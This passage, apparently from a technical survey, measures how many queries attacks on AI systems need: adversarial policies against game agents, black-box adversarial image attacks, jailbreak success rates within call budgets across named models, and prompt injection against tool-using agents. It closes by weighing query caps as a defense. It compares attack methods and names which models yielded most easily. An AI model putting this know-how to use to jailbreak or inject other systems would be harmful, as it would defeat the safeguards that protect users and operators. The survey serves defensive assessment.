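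In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) report a saving in queries. They use a surrogate to estimate when the target is paying most attention to the exploiter, and reward the exploiter for changing the target's actions at those moments. In simulated robot games, their exploiters reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training steps, compared with 20 million for the earlier method of Gleave and colleagues. In a version of the video game Pong, the number fell from 1.3 million to 1.0 million. The method requires the attacker to see the target's observations and actions.

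Bui and colleagues train a surrogate alongside the exploiter, using the exploiter's games against the target, and give the exploiter the surrogate's prediction of the target's next action. The surrogate therefore learns from situations the exploiter actually reaches, which avoids the main weakness of old recordings. But training ran for about 35 million steps against the target, so this method improves the exploiter without reducing live queries.

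The table compares win rates with those of an earlier method that uses a similar objective but no surrogate. In the last column, the surrogate also earns a reward for making the exploiter do worse.

| Game | No surrogate | Surrogate | Surrogate that also opposes the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shootout | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Runner and blocker | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo, humanoid robots | 36% | 73% | 72% |
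| Sumo, four-legged robots | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The surrogate's predictions mattered in humanoid sumo. When Bui and colleagues hid the target from the exploiters, the one with the plain surrogate still won 69% of its games, while the one without a surrogate fell to 1%. Casper tried something similar in football and saw less benefit. Even when the predictions came directly from the target, there was only some evidence that the exploiter learned faster, and the results varied too much between runs to be sure.

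### Whether surrogates are worth the trouble

Zheng and colleagues argue that training a surrogate brings "only a marginal improvement". They compare the 60% win rate that Wu and colleagues reported with a 59% win rate for the older method in the runner-and-blocker game. But the 59% comes from Zheng and colleagues' own rerun of the older method, which Wu and colleagues had measured at 50%. Wu and colleagues also describe their 60% as an average for the robot games. The one-point gap between the two sets of experiments is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate made no difference.

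Bui and colleagues' results suggest that the objection may be right about this game, where adding a surrogate didn't raise the win rate. They also show that it doesn't hold everywhere, since the win rate in humanoid sumo doubled with a surrogate.

The objection also concerns win rates, whereas an attacker who pays for live queries cares about how many it takes to reach a given win rate. Wu and colleagues saved 9 million of 20 million live steps. Zheng and colleagues reached a win rate of 83.91% without a surrogate, but that figure doesn't measure how many live steps they needed. A surrogate may well be unnecessary for someone who can query the target freely. On a live service that limits or charges for each step, it could nearly halve the number needed, even if the finished exploiter wins no more often.

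## Finding a harmful input with few queries

An attacker who can tamper with what the target observes can sometimes exploit it without training an opponent, by finding a small change, such as a slight color shift in a camera image, that makes the target choose a bad action. Researchers developed most of the methods for finding such changes on image classifiers, which are networks that name what a picture shows. The best methods now need only dozens of queries per picture, where a query is one input sent to the target for one output.

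### Measuring a gradient from outside

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of some score, such as the target's confidence in the right answer, and change the input to lower it. Without that access, the attacker can measure the gradient by querying. They raise one input number slightly and query, lower it slightly and query again, then divide the difference in scores by the distance between the two inputs:

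slope for number *i* ≈ (L(*x* + δe*ᵢ*) − L(*x* − δe*ᵢ*)) / 2δ

Here L is the score, *x* is the input, δ is the size of the nudge, and e*ᵢ* means that only number *i* changes. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries for each number in the input.

| Input | Numbers | Queries per gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Game observation listing 115 values | 115 | 230 |
| Game frame, 84 by 84 pixels, one value each | 7,056 | 14,112 |
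| Color image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 301,056 |

An attack usually takes several steps, each requiring a new gradient, so the method is impractical for photographs on most live services. It needs few queries when the agent reads only a short list of numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020), which attacks a controller for electric delivery vehicles, treats the computation as insignificant for this reason.

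### Searching with fewer queries

The attacker can instead change all the numbers at once in a random direction. Two queries give the slope along that direction, and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. An attack based on natural evolution strategies works this way. Using fifty directions takes 100 queries, however large the image is.

The estimate is very rough. For a 224 by 224 color image, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about √(50/150,528), or 0.02, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But a rough gradient is often enough for an attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that an attack can succeed more than 70% of the time if it gets the direction right for just the most influential 20 to 30% of input numbers.

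An attacker can also save queries by using the fact that influential pixels tend to sit next to each other. Xiao and colleagues measure the influence of a random sample of pixels, keep the influential ones, measure their neighbors, and repeat. On 84 by 84 frames from a driving game, this took about 1,200 to 6,100 queries instead of 14,112 and did similar damage.

The attacker can also learn such knowledge from data. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) searches inside an image generator rather than among raw pixels. Its best method cut the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 21.3% with 60 queries at each active step of the generation, and to 12.1% with 120. The strongest attack developed on other models cut accuracy to 17.7% without querying the target, so an attacker who has similar models to practice on would gain only 5.6 points by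 using 120 queries per step.

Random search doesn't use a gradient. Square Attack (2020) changes a randomly placed square of the image, makes one query, and keeps the change if the score moves toward the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared Square Attack with other methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. All four methods in the table had the same limit on the overall size of the change.

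| Method | What the target returns | Success | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 53% | 335 |
| Bandits (gradient estimates that exploit correlations) | Scores | 44% | 635 |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | 31% | 681 |
| Attack policy trained on other pictures | Scores | 59% | 315 |

The last method, Domico and colleagues' own, uses reinforcement learning to carry experience from one picture to the next. It needs 20 fewer queries per success than Square Attack, but its training took 1,200 updates. If each update used 2,048 queries, the software's default, that is about 2.5 million queries. The attacker would have to fool the model with more than 100,000 pictures to save that many, not counting the queries saved by failing less often.

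Domico and colleagues also report a much larger advantage on another dataset, where their policy's success rate was 17 percentage points higher and it used about a third fewer queries. But there the policy made changes averaging 0.42 in size, while Square Attack had to stay within 0.30.

### When the target returns only a decision

All the methods that follow scores downhill fail if the target returns nothing but its decision. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls these two cases score-based and decision-based, and describes score-based attacks as generally stronger. In the decision-based case almost every small change leaves the answer as it was, which gives the attacker no hint about where to go next. The attacker therefore works at the boundary, where the answer changes. HopSkipJump (2020) does this as follows:

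1. Start from an input that the target already gets wrong, such as an unrelated picture.
2. Search between it and the original picture for the point where the answer flips, halving the gap each time. Ten queries locate that point to within a thousandth of the distance.
3. Try small random changes around that point. Average their directions, counting a change as positive if the target gets the result wrong and negative if it gets it right. The average points toward more errors.
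4. Step that way, search back toward the original, and repeat until the remaining change is small enough.

Query counts have fallen a long way since the earliest attacks. In 2017, ZOO used finite differences to attack image classifiers, updating a few pixels at a time because estimating a full gradient took too many queries. Natural evolution strategies followed in 2018. The Boundary Attack, the first decision-based method, took random steps along the decision boundary and originally needed over 100,000 queries per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. According to *Rewriting the Budget*, later methods cut that by a factor of 10 to 1,000. By 2020, HopSkipJump and Square Attack had reduced typical counts to hundreds or thousands, depending on the image and how much the attacker was allowed to change it.

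The biggest recent savings come from restricting the search. RayS (2020) considers only changes that push every input number up or down by the same amount, so it only has to find the right pattern of ups and downs. It flips a block of the pattern, keeps the flip if the decision boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. Liu and colleagues start from a better pattern, which they derive from the image without any queries, and flip whole patches that share a direction. For an ImageNet picture, this reduces about 150,000 choices to between 6,000 and 20,000.

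The result was tested on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with 200 ImageNet pictures. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any wrong label counted as a success.

| Decision-based attack | Success within 50 queries | Success within 500 queries | Median queries per success, 500 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6% | 20.5% | 99 |
| RayS | 16.5% | 70.5% | 174 |
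| ADBA (a faster relative of RayS) | 22.5% | 87.5% | 88 |
| Liu and colleagues | 55% | 92% | 29 |

The medians leave out failures, which makes methods that succeed only on easy pictures look better than they are. But the newest attack succeeded on 55% of all pictures within 50 queries, so its median is at most 50 even with failures counted. The attack also worked on four commercial services, including Google Cloud Vision, in about 10 to 20 queries.

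These figures help show how much an operator gains by hiding scores. For an ordinary classifier and an attacker who will accept any mistake, the gap in queries between score-based and decision-based attacks has largely closed. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as needing dozens of queries and decision-based ones as needing thousands.

An attacker needs many more queries to cause one particular mistake than to cause any mistake. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) attacked an ImageNet classifier both ways with up to 5,000 queries. They could force some wrong label on 94% of pictures with a maximum change of 0.03. They could force a label chosen in advance on only 40%, even though they allowed changes nearly seven times as large. This rose to 77% when they used 30 example pictures of the chosen category instead of one.

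The success rate also depends on the number of possible answers. At a maximum change of 0.03, Yuan and colleagues forced the chosen label on 81% of pictures when there were 10 categories and on 30% when there were 100. Many game-playing agents choose among a dozen or so actions, so the difficulty of forcing a specific action may be closer to that of the 10-category case.

Adversarial training, which means training the target on altered inputs, made a far bigger difference than hiding scores, cutting that 81% to 5.7%. An assessor who uses a query count from an undefended classifier could therefore badly underestimate how many queries it takes to attack a hardened one.

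### What changes when the target is an agent

An attacker can query the same picture repeatedly, but an agent acts on each observation and its situation changes. Without resets, the attacker can try a second alteration of the same observation only if the service returns an action without carrying it out. If the agent has a memory, each trial query changes that too, so the attacker must also be able to restore it to repeat the test under the same conditions.

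The attacker also has little time to query the agent. Casper's football agents act ten times a second, for 3,000 steps a game. If such an agent took 115 numbers as input, estimating one gradient per step by finite differences, with two queries per number, would take 2,300 queries a second and 690,000 a game. Even an attack that needed only 29 queries per step would make 87,000 a game.

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) estimates that each black-box attack on an agent's observations takes roughly hundreds to thousands of queries. Repeating such an attack at every step of an episode would take millions of queries.

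A wrong action may do no harm. A racing car can steer badly for a tenth of a second on a straight road and recover, so an attacker who counts altered actions will overestimate the damage. The attacker needs to measure the result of the whole episode, which means running it to the end. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) therefore alters a small fraction of the pixels, only at selected moments, and finds the alterations by querying the agent.

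Xiao and colleagues save queries by using the same alteration over and over. They collect the first frames of an episode and pick the fifth of them in which the target's estimates of its possible actions differ most, since choosing wrongly costs most there. They then average the gradients from those frames into one alteration and add it to every later frame. In Pong, the first 10 frames were enough, while the racing game Enduro took 160. With full finite differences, that comes to about 28,000 queries for Pong and 450,000 for Enduro, all made near the start. Adding random noise in the same way had little effect. (Choosing frames like this requires a target that reveals its estimates. An attacker who sees only actions would have to choose some other way.)

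An attacker can also train a network that produces an alteration for any frame. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this to attack robots that steer by camera images. Once trained, the network makes no queries. With each pixel changed by at most about 3%, it cut the robot's score in a simulated running task to 1.6, compared with 151 for a standard white-box attack.

Training took far more queries. SEBA alternates between two training phases of 5,000 steps each and repeats the pair 20 times, which implies at least 200,000 responses from the target. The attacker also has to see the target's rewards. SEBA learns a model that predicts the next frame, which saves time in the real environment but not queries, because it still needs the target's actions on the predicted frames. If a fresh search took 50 queries per frame, the trained network would use fewer queries in total after about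 4,000 frames.

An attacker with recordings can use a surrogate instead of querying the target. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) aims to change an action several steps ahead, without access to the agent's training environment. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior (6,000 steps) and 12,000 steps of practice in the researchers' own simulator.

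Fan and colleagues used these recordings to learn what safe situations look like, how actions lead from one situation to the next, and roughly how a safe controller behaves. They then searched for changes to the sensor readings that should lead to an unsafe situation. Their attack beat every other method with the same access in 12 of 15 settings, and in 7 of those it also beat attacks that could see the target's internal estimates. The recordings don't have to come from the target, so keeping its logs private may not prevent the attack if recordings of a similar controller are public.

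### Disrupting a team without seeing its actions

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies attacks on a team of cooperating agents by an attacker with too little information to train a surrogate. The attacker can make small changes to what the agents observe, but can't query the agents or see their actions or rewards, and has no copy of their environment.

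The paper's idea is to make the agents disagree. In StarCraft II, a team does well by attacking the weakest enemy together. If each agent sees a different enemy as the weakest, the team splits its fire.

In the Misalign attack, the attacker can read the agents' observations and trains a network to predict what each agent sees from what its teammates see. This works because teammates observe the same environment. The attacker then alters the observations to make these predictions as wrong as possible.

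In the Hadamard attack, the attacker can't read anything. They add a fixed pattern of increases (+) and decreases (−) to each agent's observation, chosen so that any two agents' patterns are orthogonal. For four agents that each observe four numbers, the patterns could be + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − +. Any two of these match in two positions and differ in the other two.

The tests covered 22 tasks in which agents gathered food, moved shelves in a warehouse or fought StarCraft battles. In 6 of the 10 food-gathering tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attack through a surrogate trained on 5,000 steps of observations and actions. In two of the six StarCraft battles, Misalign came close to a white-box attack. Hadamard was less reliable and barely improved on random noise in three of the six.

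Misalign often needed observations from only 1,000 steps of play, and collecting up to 100,000 did not consistently help. With ten agents, 1,000 steps yield 10,000 observations. The attack uses no queries, so a query limit can't prevent it. The operator would have to protect the sensors and the links that carry their readings, because these attacks depend on altering the readings.

### When some queries cost more than others

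The counts so far treat all queries equally, but Debenedetti and colleagues argued that queries flagged by a content filter can be far worse for an attacker than the rest. In standard decision-based attacks, flagged queries make up about half the total.

*Rewriting the Budget* takes the social network X as an example, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after about 5 to 10 violations. If the limit is ten violations, an attacker using a standard attack would lose the account after about 20 posts. The earlier "stealthy" attacks avoid this by making many more harmless queries, in one case around a million for every 100 flagged ones. Those 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but the harmless ones would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit.

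The paper therefore minimizes the total:

cost = *c* × flagged queries + other queries

Here *c* is the number of ordinary queries that use as many resources as one flagged query. In the example, a flagged query uses a tenth of an account and an ordinary one uses 1/2,400, so *c* is 240.

The paper changes two parts of the standard attack. One is the search for the boundary, where the attacker starts from the side that doesn't get flagged and tests a point 1/(*c* + 1) of the way across the gap instead of the midpoint. If *c* is 9, that point is a tenth of the way across, so only about one test in ten gets flagged, but each unflagged result rules out less of the gap. With *c* at 1,000, ordinary halving cost about 2.5 times as much as this method.

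When estimating the direction, the attacker moves the random trials away from the boundary into the unflagged side, so few of them get flagged. The attacker gives those few more weight in the calculation.

The benefit of modifying the attack depends heavily on *c*. In one test, *Rewriting the Budget* set *c* to 1,000 and gave HopSkipJump a total budget of 250,000, which allows only about 500 queries if half of them get flagged. The median overall distance from the original image was 23.7 for the standard version and 12.3 for the modified one. With *c* at 2 and a budget of 10,000, the distances were 2.24 and 2.13, so the modification helps little when the penalty for flagged queries is mild.

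Against a content filter, failed attempts are riskier for the attacker than successful ones, but against an agent the reverse can be true. If the target is a self-driving car, an altered image that has no effect goes unnoticed, while one that makes the car swerve may prompt an investigation. *Rewriting the Budget* notes that its method is almost the same when successful attempts are riskier, but its experiments cover only the case where failed attempts are.

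## Language-model agents: success by number of attempts

An attacker can train one language model to exploit another, much as in games, or keep sending a model requests until it does something it should refuse. Training an exploiter has taken thousands of games in published experiments, while sending requests often takes fewer than a hundred calls to the model.

### Exploiters trained against language models

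In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a model to split coins with a second model that stayed fixed. This is the closest match to the game exploiters. In each of ten rounds, both players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both state how many of the ten coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the software divides the coins in proportion to their demands.

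The learner was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Its targets were GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, and GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI hosts. Each training step used 64 games, in which the target responded twice a round, for a total of 1,280 responses per step.

| Target | Steps before the learner began to exploit it | Games | Target responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | about 50 | 3,200 | 64,000 |
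| GPT-5 nano | about 150 | 9,600 | 192,000 |

The second row assumes that the GPT-5 nano run also used 64 games a step. The learner's lead kept growing afterwards in both cases, so training a finished exploiter would take more games. Both counts are still far below the 40,000 or more games used to train each robot exploiter, probably because the learner could already talk and follow the rules. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

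The GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run, which cost about $300 in API charges, or at most 0.16 cents per response, and took 56 hours on one data-center GPU. Both targets used their low reasoning setting, so both counts are weak evidence about models that reason for longer.

Piche and colleagues also trained a target that cooperates, retaliates against greedy demands and then forgives. New learners trained against frozen copies of it never gained an advantage over it, and learned to cooperate instead. A defense like this doesn't depend on limiting queries, although a longer or different search might have found a weakness.

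Results in bargaining are similar. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer against a fixed seller built on the same model, using 802 products. The buyer's score is roughly the share it keeps of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, or zero if there is no deal. After about 60 training iterations, the buyer scored 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 in the same role.

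The trained buyer also scored 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller that was not used in its training, while GPT-5.4 (since superseded by GPT-6) scored 0.18 as the buyer. An attacker could therefore do all the training locally and still profit from a hosted seller. But success against unfamiliar sellers partly reflects better bargaining in general, rather than exploitation of one target. The trained buyer's progress also stalled between iterations 12 and 20, when its opening offers were so low that sellers walked away, and an assessor who stopped there would have underestimated it.

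*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training either the buyer or the seller for its own gain made it bargain more effectively but less honestly. A routine language-model judge could detect the dishonesty, so an operator who reads the transcripts may notice this kind of exploiter.

In Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi's *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the attacker trained against an opponent that was also learning. Both were copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and they played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent updated its policy after every 20-round game. The attacker updated its own only after the opponent had done so several times, so it could learn how its play affected the opponent's training. By the end of training, the attacker got 3.96 points a round to the opponent's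 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners playing each other got 1 point each.

Training ran for 200 to 300 epochs, or 100,000 to 150,000 rounds if each epoch was one cycle of 500 rounds. This count is not comparable with those for fixed targets, because the attacker was changing the opponent as well as learning about it. Freezing the agent would stop this attack, but ordinary exploiter training requires a frozen agent.

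An attacker can also adapt to an opponent without training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had a model imitate its opponent from the record of past negotiations, then test possible moves on the imitation before making one. This improved its results over repeated play. Two Gemini 2.5 Flash models given only the record mostly failed to improve over 20 negotiations. Simulating moves requires local computation but no live queries.

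### Success within a budget of calls

Most of the data on language models concerns jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to get a model to fulfill a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker needs only one success per request, not a policy that wins game after game.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give every attack the same budget of *B* calls to the target and measure:

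success within *B* calls = requests that succeed in the first *B* calls ÷ all requests

They also report the average number of calls used per request. A request that succeeds on the seventh call counts as 7, and one that never succeeds counts as *B*. Refusals and any responses the attacker collects while warming up also count as calls.

Dividing the average number of calls by the success rate gives the calls per success. For example, repeated sampling, which keeps trying, succeeded on 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o within 100 calls and used 64.2 calls on average, or about 118 calls per success.

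He and colleagues compared 11 methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of GPT-OSS, and GPT-4o. Newer models have overtaken all five. On the smaller Llama, a tree search succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for repeated sampling. Within 100 calls, repeated sampling was ahead, at 96.0% to 91.5%.

Other methods need few calls. One fixed set of eight templates succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average across the five models, with at most eight calls each. Only the ReNeLLM method did better, succeeding on 98.7% with an average of 3.9 calls.

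### Why the last requests take so many calls

If every call has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the calls are independent, then:

success within *B* calls = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*

Repeated sampling succeeded on 43.5% of requests within 5 calls, which implies that *p* is 10.8%. The formula then predicts success on 99.999% of requests within 100 calls, or essentially all of the 200 test requests. The measured rate was 96.0%, so repeated sampling failed on eight of them.

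The formula fails because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half have a 20% chance of success per call and half have a 1% chance. The average is about 10%, for which the formula predicts nearly 100% success after 100 calls, but only 82% of the requests succeed. The easy requests mostly succeed early, so later calls go to the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms that individual requests follow the simple formula even when the average success rate over many requests grows much more slowly.

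*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests still unsolved after *B* calls is then:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *B* − 1)/(α + β + *B* − 1)

The table below applies both formulas to He and colleagues' results for repeated sampling, averaged over the five models on a second set of 100 requests. The middle column uses *p* = 9.2%, the success rate on the first call. The last column uses α = 0.5 and β = 4.93, which were chosen to match the measured rates at 1 and 100 calls.

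| Calls | Measured success | Same chance for every request | Beta-distributed chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 27% | 38% | 30% |
| 10 | 38% | 62% | 43% |
| 30 | 60% | 94% | 63% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% | 71% |
| 100 | 79% | over 99.9% | 79% |

For large budgets, the unsolved share in the Beta model shrinks in proportion to *B* raised to the power −α. With α at 0.5, halving the number of unsolved requests takes about four times as many calls. (Part of the spread here is between models rather than requests.)

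Extrapolating this curve far beyond 100 calls is risky. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested an attack that worked on nearly every call for some requests and never in 100 calls for many others, a pattern that no single Beta distribution can represent. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, and fits the differences between requests with another distribution. The data can't easily settle which is right, because 100 failures in a row don't distinguish a request that never works from one that works 1% of the time, which would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 calls.

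### What this means for a cap

When an attacker needs one particular request to succeed, a cap on calls mainly helps against the harder requests. In the table, cutting the budget from 100 calls to 10 lowers the success rate of repeated sampling from 79% to 38%. But ReNeLLM still succeeds on 92% of the same requests within 10 calls and 84% within 5, so a cap low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary conversations.

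An attacker who will accept any success can do better by switching to a different request after each failure. If every call goes to a different, randomly chosen request, the simple formula applies again. With an average chance of 9.2% per call, 30 calls give a 94% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% if all 30 go to the same request. A cap of 30 calls is therefore weak protection for a service where a single successful attack would be serious, even if attackers can't get around the cap by opening more accounts.

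The effect of a cap also depends on which attack the operator tests. He and colleagues tried several methods on newer models with a budget of 20 calls, including one of their own design:

| Target | Repeated sampling | New method | New method's calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 85% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 80% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 46% | 31 |

Across the three models, the new method succeeded on 19% of requests with one call, 46% with five and 70% with twenty, so even a very tight cap on calls would have left much of its success intact. An operator who tested GPT-5 only with repeated sampling would instead have concluded that a 20-call cap blocks nearly everything. All three models have since been superseded.

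### Easy and resistant models

The number of queries varies widely between models. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran the same multi-turn attack on ten models with 100 requests each. For each request, the attack stopped once it succeeded and otherwise kept trying other conversations up to a limit. Total queries ranged from 893 for Mistral Large 3 to 24,456 for GPT-OSS-20B, a factor of 27.

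Those totals include calls to the attacker's own model, which wrote the attacks and judged the responses. Calls to the target alone range from 115 to 8,038, a factor of 70. The totals understate this spread because the attacker's model uses several calls to prepare for each request, even when the target complies immediately.

| Target | Success | Calls to the target | Calls to write the attacks | Target calls per success |
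|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 115 | 663 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 306 | 780 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 715 | 1,189 | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1,269 | 1,632 | 13 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2,409 | 2,806 | 24 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3,318 | 3,689 | 35 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 2,804 | 3,050 | 67 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 4,260 | 4,543 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 8,038 | 8,380 | 103 |
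| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 7,974 | 8,353 | 109 |

A high success rate doesn't mean an attack needs few calls. Attacks on Cogito 2.1 succeeded for 96% of requests but took about 30 times as many calls per success as attacks on Mistral Large 3. No usable cap on calls would help protect a model like Mistral Large 3, but a limit of a few dozen calls per request could stop many of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-OSS.

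Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking share an architecture, but the second reasons at length before answering. The attack succeeded less than half as often against Kimi K2 Thinking and took five times as many calls per success. Changing the model's settings can therefore raise the number of calls an attacker needs, even without a limit on accounts.

The success rates may be somewhat too high, because the same model wrote the attacks and judged the results. A second judge agreed with its judgments on 79% of a sample. Newer models have since replaced most of the ten that Young tested in December 2025.

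### Tool-using agents at equal cost

In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads. Each attempt takes a complete run of the agent, which can include many model calls. Damianakis and Psounis's *AUTOPI* (2026) gave the attacks equal computing budgets rather than equal numbers of attempts. The budgets included any training the attacker did beforehand.

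Damianakis and Psounis mainly targeted Qwen3.6-35B, a recent open model, on 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard test of language-model agents. They ran their own attack, AUTOPI, with two search strategies.

| Attack | Training beforehand | Attempts allowed per scenario | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | at least 78 GPU-hours | 41 | 84% |
| AUTOPI, narrow search | none | up to 601 | 68% |
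| PIMiner | about 2 GPU-hours | 32 | 57% |
| AUTOPI, broad search | none | up to 529 | 43% |

AUTOPI could make so many attempts because each one used only about 0.6 GPU-seconds, compared with about 1.8 for Climbing the Hill and 14 for PIMiner, not counting training. Equal compute is the right basis for comparison when the attacker runs the target locally. On a live service, the number of attempts matters more, and the trained attack has a much larger advantage. Climbing the Hill took at most 49 agent runs per success, while AUTOPI's broad search took about 750.

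Training also took queries, but to other models. Climbing the Hill trained its released version against paid models up to GPT-5.6 Terra. The operator of a new target would not see those queries, and the first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B already succeeded in 43% of scenarios.

The second target, Claude Haiku 5.5, was far harder to attack. A single standard injection worked in 4 of 97 scenarios, and AUTOPI's broad search raised that to 6 with up to 529 attempts each. Climbing the Hill succeeded in 5 with 100 attempts. Raising the cap from 100 attempts to 500 would hardly help these attacks against this model. Damianakis and Psounis did not test stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have cost too much.

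When more attempts barely raise the success rate, the cause may also be the attacker's search method rather than the target's resistance. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attack in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attack concentrated on one type of injection, the model withstood it in only 36% of scenarios.

### Trading target calls for attacker calls

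Many jailbreak methods use the attacker's own language model to prepare each attempt. More preparation can reduce the number of calls to the target, and He and colleagues measured this tradeoff by counting preparation separately from calls to the target.

To succeed on 60% of requests to the smaller Llama, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call and made 17.5 calls to the attacker's model on average. A simpler method, PAIR, needed a budget of 13 target calls but made only 7.1 attacker calls. PAIR makes one attacker call for each target call, so it also used about seven target calls on average. ReNeLLM therefore saved about six target calls at the price of ten more attacker calls:

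(17.5 − 7.1) ÷ (7.1 − 1) ≈ 1.7

ReNeLLM is cheaper if a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call. The attacker's model in this test was Qwen2.5-7B, which runs on a single consumer graphics card. A call to a large hosted model usually costs far more than a call to Qwen2.5-7B and also risks a ban, so most attackers of a live service would choose ReNeLLM despite the extra preparation. The calculation leaves out other local costs, such as running the separate model that ReNeLLM uses to check its drafts.

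A higher price per target call should push attackers further toward local preparation, but the number of attacker calls needed to save one target call depends on the method, and a better method can reduce both. The new method from He and colleagues averaged seven target calls and seven attacker calls per request across five models, with an 81% success rate. On the same requests, ReNeLLM averaged 18.7 attacker calls and had a 57% success rate.

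An attacker can also run the entire search on an open model. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) found 40 successful attacks on GPT-OSS-120B and replayed them unchanged on hosted models. Each replay takes one call to the hosted model.

| Hosted model | Success | Live calls per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 1.4 |
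| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 6.7 |

These rates cover only requests that had already worked on the open model, and newer models have superseded all five hosted ones. But even for the two Claude models, an attacker who would accept any success would need only about six or seven live calls on average.

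## Limiting queries: caps, accounts and detection

Most of the measures below affect only live queries, so they matter mainly against people who train on the live service, imitate the agent, search for harmful inputs or repeatedly prompt a language model.

| Measure | Routes it can make harder | How attackers get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Caps per account | Live training, collecting examples for a surrogate, long searches | Opening more accounts |
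| Identity checks | The same routes, by making accounts harder to get | False or stolen identities, resellers |
| Returning only actions | Surrogates, gradient estimates | Methods that need only actions |
| Withholding recordings | Surrogates | Recording the agent themselves, buying other people's logs |
| Detecting suspicious queries | Live training, harmful inputs, prompt searches | Spreading out or disguising the queries |
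| Changing or randomizing the agent | All routes, including copies and transfer | Training again on the new version |

### What a cap is worth

Let *Q* be the number of queries an attack needs, *k* the number each account may make, and *a* the cost of one more account. Then:

accounts needed = *Q* / *k*

cost added by the cap = *a* × *Q* / *k*

The cap in effect adds *a*/*k* to the cost of each query, so how much it deters an attacker depends on the cost of an extra account. The next table applies a cap of 1,000 queries per account to counts from earlier sections, using an illustrative price of $5 per account.

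| Attack | Live queries | Accounts | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with ReNeLLM | about 4 calls | 1 | $5 |
| An expert's 15 games of Go | 1,600 moves | 2 | $10 |
| Exploiter that begins to beat GPT-5 nano | 192,000 responses | 192 | $960 |
| Robot exploiter, one training run | 20 million steps | 20,000 | $100,000 |
| Cyclic Go exploiter, if trained live | 136 million moves | 136,000 | $680,000 |

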